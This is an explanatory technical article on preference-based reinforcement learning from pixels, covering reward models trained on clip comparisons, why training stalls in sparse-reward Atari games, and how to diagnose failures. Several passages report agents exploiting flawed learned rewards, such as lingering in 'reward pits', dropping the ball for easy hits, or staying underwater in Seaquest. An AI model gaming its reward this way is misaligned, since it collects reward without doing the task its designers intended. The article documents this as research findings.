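# Exploration in preference-based reinforcement learning from pixels

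## Learning a task from comparisons of video clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game, from a person's comparisons of its behaviour. The person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such picks to predict a numerical reward, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of that predicted reward as it can. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to two 2011 papers and treat it as one branch of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the wider family of methods that became well known through the training of language models.

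The method suits tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula or perform themselves. Nobody knows exactly which function of a robot's sensor readings would reward it for scrambling an egg, and a person cannot demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged machine, but most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one. Because people can only compare things the agent has already done, the agent's search for new behaviour matters even more than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

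At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and chooses an action, such as a joystick move or a set of motor torques. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, which in this field is a neural network. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment then returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

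$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away is weighted at about 37% of its full value. Preference-based reinforcement learning differs from this setup only in where the reward comes from.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method the form that most later work has kept. Three processes run side by side:

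1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a teacher, who compares them.
3. The reward model, which is the network that predicts the rewards, trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the agent carries on with the updated predictions.

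The clips in their experiments lasted one to two seconds. The teacher could prefer the left clip, prefer the right clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair, so a whole run required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The system chose pairs on which the predictions of several separately trained reward models differed, though on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.

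The comparisons have to continue while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they repeated the same rally over and over.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons, collected throughout training, performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Neither the policy nor the reward model took pixels as input. On seven Atari games, both networks took pixels as input, and the results were more mixed. With about 3,300 computer-generated comparisons, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Breakout and Space Invaders it improved substantially but did not reach that level, and on Qbert it failed to clear the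 first level with 5,500 human comparisons. Each result with human teachers comes from a single run, so the ranking of individual games is not very reliable. The best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot that does backflips, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, again without pixel input to either network.

### From a choice to a reward

A comparison contains no numbers, so the reward model needs a rule that connects its predictions to the teacher's choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward of one step. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is

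$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the teacher's actual answers probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison this is

$$-y\log \hat P - (1-y)\log(1-\hat P)$$

where $\hat P$ is short for the predicted probability above and $y$ records the answer: 1 if the teacher prefers the first clip, 0 for the second, and 0.5 for a tie.

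Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 1.0 over the first clip and 0.0 over the second. The predicted preference for the first clip is $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0}) = 2.718/3.718$, or about 0.73. What happens next depends on the answer:

| Teacher's answer | Loss | Effect on the gap between the two sums |
|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 0.31 | Widens a little |
| Second clip is better | 1.31 | Shrinks strongly, towards reversal |
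| Tie | 0.81 | Shrinks a little |

A tie therefore changes the reward model only if the two sums differ. If they are equal, the loss for a tie is already at its minimum of 0.69.

The formula implies that a teacher almost never errs when the gap is large, but anyone who clicks through hundreds of pairs will sometimes make such errors. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which moves the 0.73 above to about 0.71. The formula also gives every moment of a clip the same weight. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) argues that people react to remarkable moments, such as a fall, and that what happened earlier in a clip affects how they judge the rest. Its model learns a weight for each moment. The plain version is still the usual choice. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), for example, keeps both the formula and the loss but replaces the human teacher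 with a vision-language model, an AI system that reads images and text.

Comparisons do not fully determine the reward. Adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step raises both clips' sums by the same amount, because the clips are equally long, so the predicted preferences don't change and the offset is arbitrary. The scale is arbitrary in a slightly different sense. Doubling every reward changes the predicted probabilities (0.73 becomes 0.88) but not the order of the clips or the best policy. The scale mostly reflects how consistent the teacher's answers are and how strongly training discourages extreme predictions.

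The reinforcement learning algorithm is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because its learning rates suit rewards of a certain size. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Any added exploration bonus has to be sized with this rescaling in mind. A bonus of 0.1 would dominate rewards with a standard deviation of 0.05 but have little effect if the standard deviation were 10.

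### What the networks see

Training is end to end from pixels when the policy and the reward model both take raw images as input, with no hand-made features (such as a ball's position found by a separate program) and no state vector, the short list of true physical quantities that a simulator can supply. The 2017 Atari experiments meet this definition. Both networks received four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and the researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not use it. In the robot experiments, the human teachers watched video, but both networks took the simulator's physical quantities as input, so the training was not end to end from pixels.

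Image inputs are much larger than state vectors. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) includes a simulated two-legged walker whose state vector has 24 entries. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gave agents three stacked colour frames, or 63,504 numbers, because a single frame does not show speed. When trained on the true reward instead of comparisons, a standard algorithm scored 974 out of 1,000 on the walking task from state vectors and 33 from pixels. Better image-based methods of the same period reached 949, so improved technique could close most of the gap. Still, a method that works on state vectors may fail on pixels for reasons unrelated to the comparisons.

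Many published set-ups fall in between. In *CoRe* (2026), a vision-language model supplies the comparisons, but the policy learns from state vectors. In the image-based version of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the policy sees images, while a hand-written part of the reward can use the robot's physical state. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports its main results on state vectors and tests an image-based reward model in an appendix, starting with 150 comparisons instead of 8.

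Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) say they used state vectors and frequent rewards in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, because images and rare rewards bring extra problems of representation and exploration. This was a sensible way to isolate reward learning, but it means the benchmark doesn't test methods on the problems that someone training from pixels will face.

### Scripted teachers and test beds

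Most of the comparisons in this literature come from a scripted teacher rather than from people. A scripted teacher is a few lines of code that adds up the true reward in each clip and labels the clip with the larger sum as preferred. The agent never sees the true reward. These labels are instant and free, so researchers can repeat an experiment ten times with different random seeds. They can also grade the trained agent against the same true reward.

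Perfect scripted teachers are unrealistic, so *B-Pref* adds human failings in a controlled way. Its teachers can flip 10% of their answers, give more weight to the end of a clip, declare a tie when the sums are close, or skip a pair when neither clip contains enough of the desired behaviour. Wrong answers often hurt the agents' performance badly, but ties and skips did not, and they even helped on a four-legged walking task. Neither network saw pixels in these tests.

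Kim and colleagues asked people and a scripted teacher to compare the same pairs of clips and found high rates of disagreement on every task they tried, partly because the people considered which way a robot was heading, which was not part of the script's criteria. Older reward models that did well with the script on some of the easier tasks did worse with people, in experiments that also did not use pixels. A good result with a scripted teacher is therefore best read as evidence about the learning algorithm, not about how well it would work with human teachers.

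Three test beds account for most of the experiments:

- Atari 2600 games, which researchers run through a common interface that *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced. The agent normally sees the screen, so images are the default.
- DeepMind Control, a set of simulated bodies that must balance, walk, run or reach. Each step earns between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000. The default input is a state vector, with images as an option. *V-Simba* (2026) still treats it as a standard benchmark and trains from images on 18 of its tasks.
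- Meta-World, a collection of simulated robotic manipulation tasks such as pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. Researchers usually report the share of successful attempts.

### Reusing experience when the reward changes

An on-policy reinforcement learning algorithm learns only from steps that the current policy has recently produced, and then discards them. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from steps that earlier policies produced, which it keeps in a replay buffer. Off-policy learning needs far less interaction with the environment, but it causes a problem when the reward comes from a model that keeps changing. Each stored step keeps the reward that the model predicted at the time, so after a few rounds of comparisons the agent is training on rewards predicted by different versions of the model.

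Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using on-policy algorithms. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved it more directly, by replacing every stored reward in the buffer with a fresh prediction each time the reward model changes. If an early model gave 0.8 to a step in which the robot lay on its back, and the current model gives it −0.3, the agent now learns from −0.3. This relabelling greatly improved performance on a four-legged walking task. With 1,400 scripted comparisons, the full method matched an agent that learned from the true reward on three locomotion tasks, while an updated version of the 2017 method fell short with as many as 2,100. Neither network took pixels as input. *CoRe* still relabels its entire buffer after each reward update. Relabelling takes more computation with images, since every stored frame has to pass through the reward network again.

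Relabelling changes the rewards assigned to the agent's past experience but adds no new experience, so the replay buffer and the clips drawn from it contain only what the agent has happened to do.

### Where new behaviour comes from

Exploration means trying actions whose consequences the agent does not yet know, even though they may earn less reward than actions it already knows. In most of the systems above, exploration comes from randomness. An untrained policy acts roughly at random, and Christiano and colleagues took their first 500 Atari comparisons from such a policy. During training, the policy still draws its actions from a probability distribution, so it sometimes takes an action other than the one it currently favors.

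Left alone, that distribution tends to narrow as the agent grows confident. Many algorithms counter this with a reward for policy entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Soft Actor-Critic, the off-policy algorithm in *PEBBLE*, maximises

$$\sum_t \left( r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)) \right)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy $\pi$ at observation $o_t$ and $\alpha$ sets its price. For the robot tasks, the weight on entropy was the only setting of the reinforcement learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues adjusted, because a changing reward can otherwise leave the agent exploring too little.

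Policy entropy measures the randomness of actions, not the variety of states they lead to. A robot that twitches every joint at random has very high policy entropy but may never leave the floor. Lee and colleagues point out the same problem with the random policy at the start of training, which covers few states and produces incoherent behaviour that a teacher would struggle to judge.

A human teacher can sometimes make up for weak exploration. In the Atari driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns slowly from the game's score. Christiano and colleagues found that their human teachers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which they could do because some of the clips showed the agent getting closer to another car. The agent that learned from these comparisons, with pixels as input to both its policy and reward networks, outperformed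 the one that learned from the score.

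## Why training from pixels can stall

In some tasks, an untrained agent may make none of the early progress that teachers could reward in Enduro, so its clips are all equally far from the goal. The teacher's answers then carry almost no information, and a reward model trained on them can't guide the agent toward better behavior. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) names this as one of two basic weaknesses of the method (the other is that a person comparing clips can provide only a few hundred bits of information an hour). Random exploration reaches few of the situations that matter, and teachers can't express preferences about situations that never appear in the clips.

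### The circle, step by step

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, is the standard example. The player has to climb ladders, jump and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key, and the score stays at zero until the player reaches it. Suppose an agent has to learn the game end to end from pixels, with preference comparisons as its only feedback.

1. The policy network starts with random weights, so the agent dithers near its starting point. Some algorithms add very little randomness beyond that. The agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained took a random action in 10% of its steps at first and in 1% after the first 100,000 steps. Otherwise it took whichever action its network rated highest.
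2. The system cuts clips from this behaviour. At 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, almost every clip shows the same small figure on the same platform.
3. The teacher calls most pairs a tie or discards them with "can't tell".
4. The reward model trains on what remains. An untrained reward network outputs small random values, and ties flatten them without pointing towards the key. The usual rescaling then magnifies whatever is left. If the leftover differences have a standard deviation of 0.001 and the target is 0.05, it multiplies meaningless differences by 50.
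5. The policy trains on the result. If the predicted reward is flat, no action is better than any other. If it is arbitrary, the agent learns to collect it wherever it happens to lie, perhaps at the left edge of the platform. The next clips look much like the last ones.

In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes over the first comparisons before the policy began to learn, to lower the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained model. This precaution only helps if the reward model can learn something from those comparisons.

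The agent can escape this circular dependence if an arbitrary reward happens to send it towards the key. Some tasks never have the problem. In Pong, a random player loses points constantly, so clips with and without a lost point are available from the start.

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) found that people often couldn't choose between similar clips. They showed five people 105 pairs of videos of a walking four-legged robot and asked which video in each pair was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. Participants answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time when the two gaits were almost equally close to the reference, but always chose one when the gap was large. All the gaits came from trained policies, so the study didn't test the incoherent twitching of an untrained one, which is probably harder to judge.

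The pairs that people could not decide between may have looked different. A robot that crouches too low and one that stands too tall are easy to tell apart, but they can be equally wrong. So varied behaviour helps only if it varies in a way the teacher cares about.

### What a tie teaches the reward model

The loss from the previous section shows why ties alone lead nowhere. Write $d$ for the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, so that the predicted preference for the first clip is $\hat P = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. For a tie the loss is

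$$L_{\text{tie}}(d) = -\tfrac12 \log \hat P - \tfrac12 \log (1-\hat P) = \log\left(2\cosh\tfrac{d}{2}\right)$$

For a tie, the slope of the loss is $\hat P - \tfrac12$. The loss reaches its minimum of $\log 2$, or about 0.693, at $d = 0$, where the slope is zero. When the teacher prefers the first clip, the slope is $\hat P - 1$, which is $-\tfrac12$ at $d = 0$. A tie therefore produces no gradient when the reward model is flat, while a preference produces a strong one.

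If every answer is a tie, a model that predicts the same reward for every image has the lowest possible loss. Ibarz and colleagues also penalized the square of their reward model's predictions to prevent overfitting, which pulls an uninformed model's predictions towards zero for every image.

Ties also make the loss hard to interpret. If a share $q$ of pairs are ties, the average loss cannot fall below $0.693q$. With 95% ties, the lowest possible loss is 0.658, only 0.035 below the 0.693 scored by a model that has learned nothing. Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of ties in Montezuma's Revenge and in Private Eye, a detective game with similarly rare rewards, because in most pairs neither clip contained any reward.

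Christiano and colleagues were less worried about ties, noting that they still give the reward model significant information as long as they aren't too common. For example, suppose the teacher prefers a clip in which the agent takes a key to a clip from the starting platform. From this comparison alone, the reward model can't distinguish the effect of the key from that of the platform beside it, so it may reward both. If the teacher later calls a tie between a clip on that second platform, without the key, and one at the start, training on the tie pulls their predicted reward sums together and removes the reward from the platform. Ties can correct rewards that the model already predicts in this way, but they can't create new ones.

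In the seven games that Christiano and colleagues used, ties never made up a large majority of the data. They credit this to comparing clips instead of single frames, because a clip is more likely to contain a reward. Their games did not include Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

Forcing a teacher to pick a winner between equally good clips harms training more than allowing a tie. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) simulated this forced choice with a scripted teacher that answered at random whenever the true returns of the two clips were within 10% of each other. With this teacher, on a two-legged walking task without pixel input, the method of Lee and colleagues reached a return of about 350 out of 1,000, and QPA, which asks about the current policy's recent behaviour, reached about 400. The paper's own method, which compares clips from several deliberately different agents, reached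 about 750, although it had no clear advantage over QPA when the teacher was perfect.

Random answers do this damage because of the loss. When the reward model still rates all clips about equally, each random answer pushes it hard in a random direction, and a few hundred of these pushes on different clips don't reliably cancel out. Answering "equal" when neither clip was clearly better did no such harm in the *B-Pref* tests, so interfaces for collecting human comparisons should include an "equal" button.

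### How rarely random behaviour gives a useful pair

A short calculation shows how quickly the useful comparisons run out. Suppose one event earns reward, such as taking the key, and it appears in a share $p$ of clips. A pair is informative if exactly one of its clips contains the event. For two clips drawn at random, the probability of this is

$$2p(1-p)$$

Now suppose the event requires ten correct choices in a row, each between two equally likely options. Then $p = 1/2^{10} = 1/1{,}024$, and about one pair in 512 is informative. The table gives the expected number of informative pairs among 500 and 6,800 comparisons, the initial and total numbers that Ibarz and colleagues collected in their Atari experiments.

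| Correct choices needed | Share of clips with the event | Informative pairs in 500 | Informative pairs in 6,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 30 | 412 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 | 13 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With ten choices, there is a 38% chance that the first 500 comparisons contain no informative pair. Ibarz and colleagues held back $1/e$, or 37%, of the comparisons to check for overfitting, which would leave about eight of the full budget's 13 informative pairs for training the reward model. From those eight pairs, the network would have to learn which of the thousands of pixels in each frame mattered.

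The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every clip contains exactly one independent attempt at the sequence. In a real game the agent can often recover from a wrong move, which makes the event more common. But a joystick in these experiments has 18 actions instead of two, and three exact moves in a row already have odds of 1 in 5,832.
- The policy stays equally random throughout. In practice an early informative pair can make the event more common, and a misleading one can make it rarer.
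- The teacher cares about the event alone. A person may also prefer visible progress towards it.
- The system pairs clips at random.

The last assumption matters because an agent generates far more clips than people will compare. In 50 million steps it produces two million 25-step clips, and 6,800 comparisons use at most 13,600 of them. If the event takes ten choices, about 1,950 of the two million clips contain it, so a good selection method could find many more informative pairs. If it takes twenty choices, only about two clips contain it, which is too few for any selection method to help much, so the agent has to change its behavior.

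### What images add

An agent that receives the player's coordinates as a state vector has the same small chance of finding the key, because that arithmetic doesn't depend on pixels. It would also get the same ambiguous answers, since a human teacher watches video regardless of what the networks take as input. Images add further difficulties that make the cycle harder to break.

The policy and the reward model must both learn visual features from images. The policy network learns its features by predicting future reward. If the reward model predicts the same reward everywhere, the correct prediction is the same for every image, so training doesn't teach the network to distinguish a key from a ladder. A state vector would list the positions of the key and the player as separate numbers, whatever the reward is.

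The reward model has less to learn from than the policy, because it learns only from labelled clips. A few thousand pairs is a small training set for an image network, and in 2018 Ibarz and colleagues tried several ways to compensate. Copying the policy's weights into the reward model, or sharing weights between the two, destabilised training. Using image layers pretrained on photographs improved results slightly on a few games, and a technique for learning from unlabelled frames helped little. Better image encoders have become available since those experiments.

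Better encoders don't remove the need for more comparisons when training from pixels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* used 150 starting comparisons for its pixel model and 8 for state vectors, even though the pixel model's encoder had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A ten-step clip for this model contains 211,680 numbers. The experiment used recorded behaviour, so poor exploration during the run can't explain the difference. However, the researchers chose 150 as a starting point and didn't show that it was the minimum needed.

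The distance between two raw images is also a poor measure of how much their difference matters to the task. Suppose an image is 84 by 84 pixels. If the key takes up 4 by 4 pixels, its disappearance changes 16 pixels. If the skull takes up 6 by 6 and rolls sideways by its own width, up to 72 pixels change. By this measure, a frame in which the skull has moved is further from the original than one in which the key is gone. A method that looks for new or varied behaviour by comparing raw images will therefore mostly find moving scenery. Learned features can have a similar problem. When Christiano and colleagues trained an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars, changes in the background confused it.

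Finally, the predicted reward on unfamiliar images is arbitrary. The comparisons constrain the reward model only on images like those in the labelled clips, and Ibarz and colleagues computed their rescaling from those clips alone. When the agent first enters a new room, most of the screen changes, and the predicted reward may be strongly negative for no good reason. If so, the agent learns to stay out of the room. Reward models that take state vectors also make arbitrary predictions in new states, but those states usually resemble old ones more closely. For example, a robot that moves a metre further than before may change only a few entries of its input. This argument is based on how the networks work, not on measurements.

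### The evidence from Atari

The original evidence comes from Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on nine Atari games for 50 million steps each. The policy and reward model both took pixels as input. A scripted teacher gave 6,800 comparisons under the full schedule and 3,400, 1,700 or about 1,130 under reduced schedules. Each setting had three runs. The researchers included Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero because these games are hard to explore.

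With preferences alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, additional comparisons did not improve performance. Collecting more comparisons may not fix a poor run, because if the agent's behaviour contains no meaningful differences, the new labels mostly repeat information from earlier ones.

The preference-only agents were limited by a lack of experience rather than by their networks, since the same system improved greatly on all three games when it also had demonstrations by a human expert.

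In most of these games, the scripted teacher did prefer a clip in which nothing happened to one in which the game ended, because the researchers hid the end of each game from the agent and gave the teacher a penalty for it instead. Some early comparisons in Montezuma's Revenge were therefore probably informative, but only about how to avoid losing, which an agent can do by standing still.

On the other six games, the agent learned something from preferences alone. It scored 19 in Pong, where the maximum is 21, and 1,600 in Enduro. With scripted comparisons, the on-policy algorithm from 2017 had scored 0 in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues used deep Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action. So when training stalls, a different reinforcement learning algorithm can make progress, even without a special exploration method.

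Failure in Montezuma's Revenge is also weaker evidence against learning from preferences than it looks, because many agents that learn from the true score fail there too. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes it as one of the most challenging exploration games, in which most methods that reward an agent for novelty fail to score at all. In the paper's reimplementation, one such method scored nothing in 50 million steps, while the paper's new method, which used no comparisons, made progress within 20 million. The comparisons in the 2018 experiments therefore can't have caused the game's basic difficulty, though they did nothing to overcome it.

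### When encouragement traps the agent

Human teachers can rescue a stalled run by encouraging promising behaviour before it earns any points, as they did in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues also used human teachers in runs where the agent had already learned from demonstrations, and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. The teachers tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences produced what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

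When a person prefers a clip of the agent walking towards a ladder, they mean that the agent should keep going that way. The reward model can't represent this because it maps images to rewards. Instead, it assigns more reward to images of the agent near the ladder, and the agent collects that reward at every step it stays there. Suppose the reward near the ladder is 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever is worth 5. If the agent leaves for 60 steps to fetch a key worth 1, it gives up about 2.3 in discounted reward and gains only 0.55, so it stays.

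The same kind of encouragement probably worked in Enduro because a car that closes on another usually ends up passing it, and then there is another car ahead. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can walk to the ladder, step back and walk to it again.

The human teachers distorted the reward in other ways too. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

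The human teachers also made simple mistakes, giving wrong answers in 5% to 10% of comparisons. In tests with a scripted teacher, errors at these rates had little effect on most games but considerably reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The reason may be that wrong answers far outnumber informative comparisons. In the ten-choice example above, only 13 of 6,800 pairs are informative, while a 5% error rate produces 340 wrong answers.

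### How an early mistake narrows later comparisons

A stalled agent keeps training, and its behaviour becomes less varied than it was at the start. In the earlier example of an event that takes ten correct choices, training on an arbitrary reward might lower the chance of making each choice correctly from 50% to 30%. The share of clips with the event would then fall from 1 in 1,024 to $0.3^{10}$, or about 1 in 170,000. If training instead raised the chance to 70%, the share would rise to about 1 in 35, and 500 comparisons would contain about 27 informative pairs. Small early differences in the reward model can therefore determine whether a run succeeds or stalls, which is one reason to run several random seeds before judging a method.

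Driss and colleagues illustrate this with a simple navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal on a flat map. After four comparisons, the reward model gave higher reward to the wrong region, so the agent went there and produced clips from that region. It was still there after 20 comparisons. A group of three agents that started from the same four comparisons found a way to the goal. Two of the three had an added reward for behaving differently from the rest. This is one chosen example. Averaged over five runs of a similar task, the single agent was far behind the group with four comparisons but had caught up when given ten, so a wrong start is not always permanent. The networks received state vectors, not pixels, and the teacher was a script.

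Kadokawa and colleagues attribute the narrowing to small policy updates, which keep each new policy's behaviour close to what the teacher has already seen, even after the reward model has changed. They tested this on the simulated four-legged robot, using scripted answers and giving the networks the robot's physical state as input. In the strictest setting, where the teacher called a tie unless one gait was clearly better, methods that compared clips from a single policy did not reach the target posture within 2,000 comparisons.

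In a further experiment without ties, where the teacher could judge every pair, the single-policy method still needed more comparisons than a method that trained a new policy from scratch after each round. Ties are therefore only part of the problem. If all the comparisons are about nearly the same behaviour, the agent may learn little from them even when the teacher judges every one correctly.

Narrowing can happen without pixels, as both of these studies found. With pixels, there is less to counteract it, because the reward model's errors on unfamiliar images are harder to predict.

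The usual labelling schedule makes a late recovery harder. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both requested comparisons at a rate that fell during training. In the 50-million-step Atari runs, the rate after $T$ steps was roughly proportional to $5{,}000{,}000/(T + 5{,}000{,}000)$. By that formula, the system had used about 2,300 of its 6,800 comparisons by the end of the first 5 million steps, when the agent had the least to show. Only about 530 were left for the final 10 million steps, so an agent that stumbles on the key late in the run has few comparisons left to learn from it.

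## Checking whether exploration is what has failed

An agent that doesn't improve may have an exploration problem, but four other faults can produce the same flat learning curve, and the remedy for one usually does nothing for the others. The five possible causes are:

- Poor coverage: the agent's clips don't contain the differences that matter to the teacher.
- A vision failure: the clips contain those differences, but the reward model can't extract them from the images.
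- A weak policy learner: the predicted reward is good, but the agent can't learn to collect it.
- Wrong labels, either because the teacher makes slips or because the teacher rewards something other than the intended task.
- Exploitation: the agent finds behaviour that the reward model overrates, and collects high predicted reward without doing the task.

Some of the tests below need a true reward, which a real task doesn't have. One solution is to run the whole system first on a stand-in task with the same environment and cameras but a goal simple enough to score in code, such as moving the gripper to a red block. A scripted teacher can then supply the comparisons.

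### The share of ties

The cheapest measurement is the share of ties in each round of comparisons. It should include the "can't tell" answers, which leave no trace in the training data. If the share stays above 90% or so from round to round, the reward model has very little to learn from and coverage is the main suspect. (Clips can also tie late in a successful run, when they are all good, so someone has to watch a few.)

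A low share of ties doesn't prove that coverage is good. One check is to take fifty pairs in which the teacher chose a winner and write down the reason for each choice. If the reason is nearly always that the robot fell over in the losing clip, the reward model is learning only about falling.

A more direct test is to supply the missing behaviour by hand. In a simulator, some episodes can start from a later point in the task, with the gripper already at the object. On a real robot, a person can move the arm. The teacher compares clips of this behaviour with the agent's own clips, and a copy of the reward model trains on the answers. If the copy predicts new comparisons well, and an agent that starts from those later points improves, then the networks work and the original run lacked this experience.

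### Whether the reward model fits the comparisons

The next test compares the reward model's loss with the lowest loss possible given the ties in the labels. Ibarz and colleagues call this minimum the label entropy and plotted the loss against it during training, with pixels as input to both networks. The loss came close to the minimum in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It was 50% to 100% above the minimum in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest, and more than four times the minimum in Enduro.

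These ratios are easy to misread. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye have so many ties that even a model that has learned nothing comes close to the floor, so their excellent ratios are weak evidence of learning. The agent played Enduro well despite its terrible ratio. Enduro's score rises continuously with the car's speed, so two almost identical clips can differ by one point, and the scripted teacher still picks a winner. The reward model missed these tiny differences but learned the important events, such as crashes, and its predictions correlated closely with the score.

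The assumption that 10% of answers are random also inflates the ratio when ties are rare. With that assumption, even a certain, correct prediction counts as only 95% likely, which gives a loss of 0.051. If 2% of pairs are ties, the floor is 0.014, but the lowest loss the model can reach is 0.064, more than four times as high.

A clearer number is the loss on held-out pairs in which the teacher chose a winner. On these pairs an uninformed model scores 0.693 whatever the share of ties, and it picks the right clip half the time. There are three patterns to look for:

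- The loss stays near 0.693 even on the training pairs. The model can't find the relevant difference in the images, or the labels are close to random.
- The loss is low on the training pairs and high on the held-out ones. The model has memorised its clips, which is a common fault of image networks with few comparisons.
- The loss is low on both, so the trouble is probably elsewhere.

The held-out set needs enough decided pairs. With only eight, a model with chance accuracy gets six or more right about 14% of the time.

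High accuracy is still not enough if the comparisons are too easy. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from a Minecraft contest in which agents received the game's camera view. The third-placed team trained an image-based reward model that picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its reward didn't visibly improve the agent. The team submitted its imitation-trained agent instead. It had generated the preference labels automatically, ranking human demonstrations above clips of the agent, the agent above a random policy, and later clips above earlier ones. A model can get most of these comparisons right by recognising how a human moves the camera, without learning anything about building a house.

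### Whether the policy learner can maximise a reward

The standard check on the policy learner is to train it on the true reward, from the same images. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) provides reference training times for DeepMind Control. Its algorithm, DrQ-v2, learns from three stacked frames, shifted at random by up to four pixels to keep the image encoder from overfitting. It learned most tasks in about eight hours each on one graphics card, but the hardest, such as making a simulated humanoid walk, needed much more training. An agent that can't learn one of the easier tasks from the true reward in roughly eight hours on similar hardware probably has a fault that more comparisons won't fix.

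If the true reward is rare, a failure is ambiguous because the agent may never find the reward. The test should therefore use a reward that gives frequent feedback.

Ibarz and colleagues compared the scores of their agents, which learned from demonstrations and scripted comparisons, with published scores for the same algorithm trained on demonstrations and the true reward. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent scored 500 with the learned reward and 12,400 with the true reward. The algorithm could therefore play the game, and the fault lay in the learned reward. The penalty that stood in for the end of a game was small, so the agent earned more reward by staying under water and shooting enemies than by surfacing for air. Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher in Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500), even though the comparisons covered less than 1% of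 the agents' steps.

Without a true reward, researchers can still use the current reward model to score saved episodes from the whole run and see whether the agent is raising the predicted reward. The predictions logged during training aren't comparable over time, because the system keeps changing the reward model and its scale. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled theirs every 100,000 steps. If recent episodes score no higher than old ones, either the predicted reward is nearly flat or the learner can't find how to increase it.

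Rerunning the experiment on state vectors instead of pixels separates vision problems from other causes, and switching the reward model and the policy one at a time is more informative than switching both. If the run recovers when only one of them gets state vectors, that network's vision was at fault. If it stays flat when both get them, the likely causes are coverage and labels. Poor exploration may still have contributed even if the run recovers, because a policy that learns faster also produces more varied clips.

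The checklist should also include ordinary software faults. Ibarz and colleagues covered the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own frames, and this mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### Predicted reward against true reward

If the true reward is available, the reward model can be tested directly against it. Ibarz and colleagues summed the true and predicted rewards over stretches of 25 steps (the length of a clip) and 1,000 steps, then plotted the true and predicted totals against each other. If the points fall on a straight line, the two rewards agree up to scale and offset.

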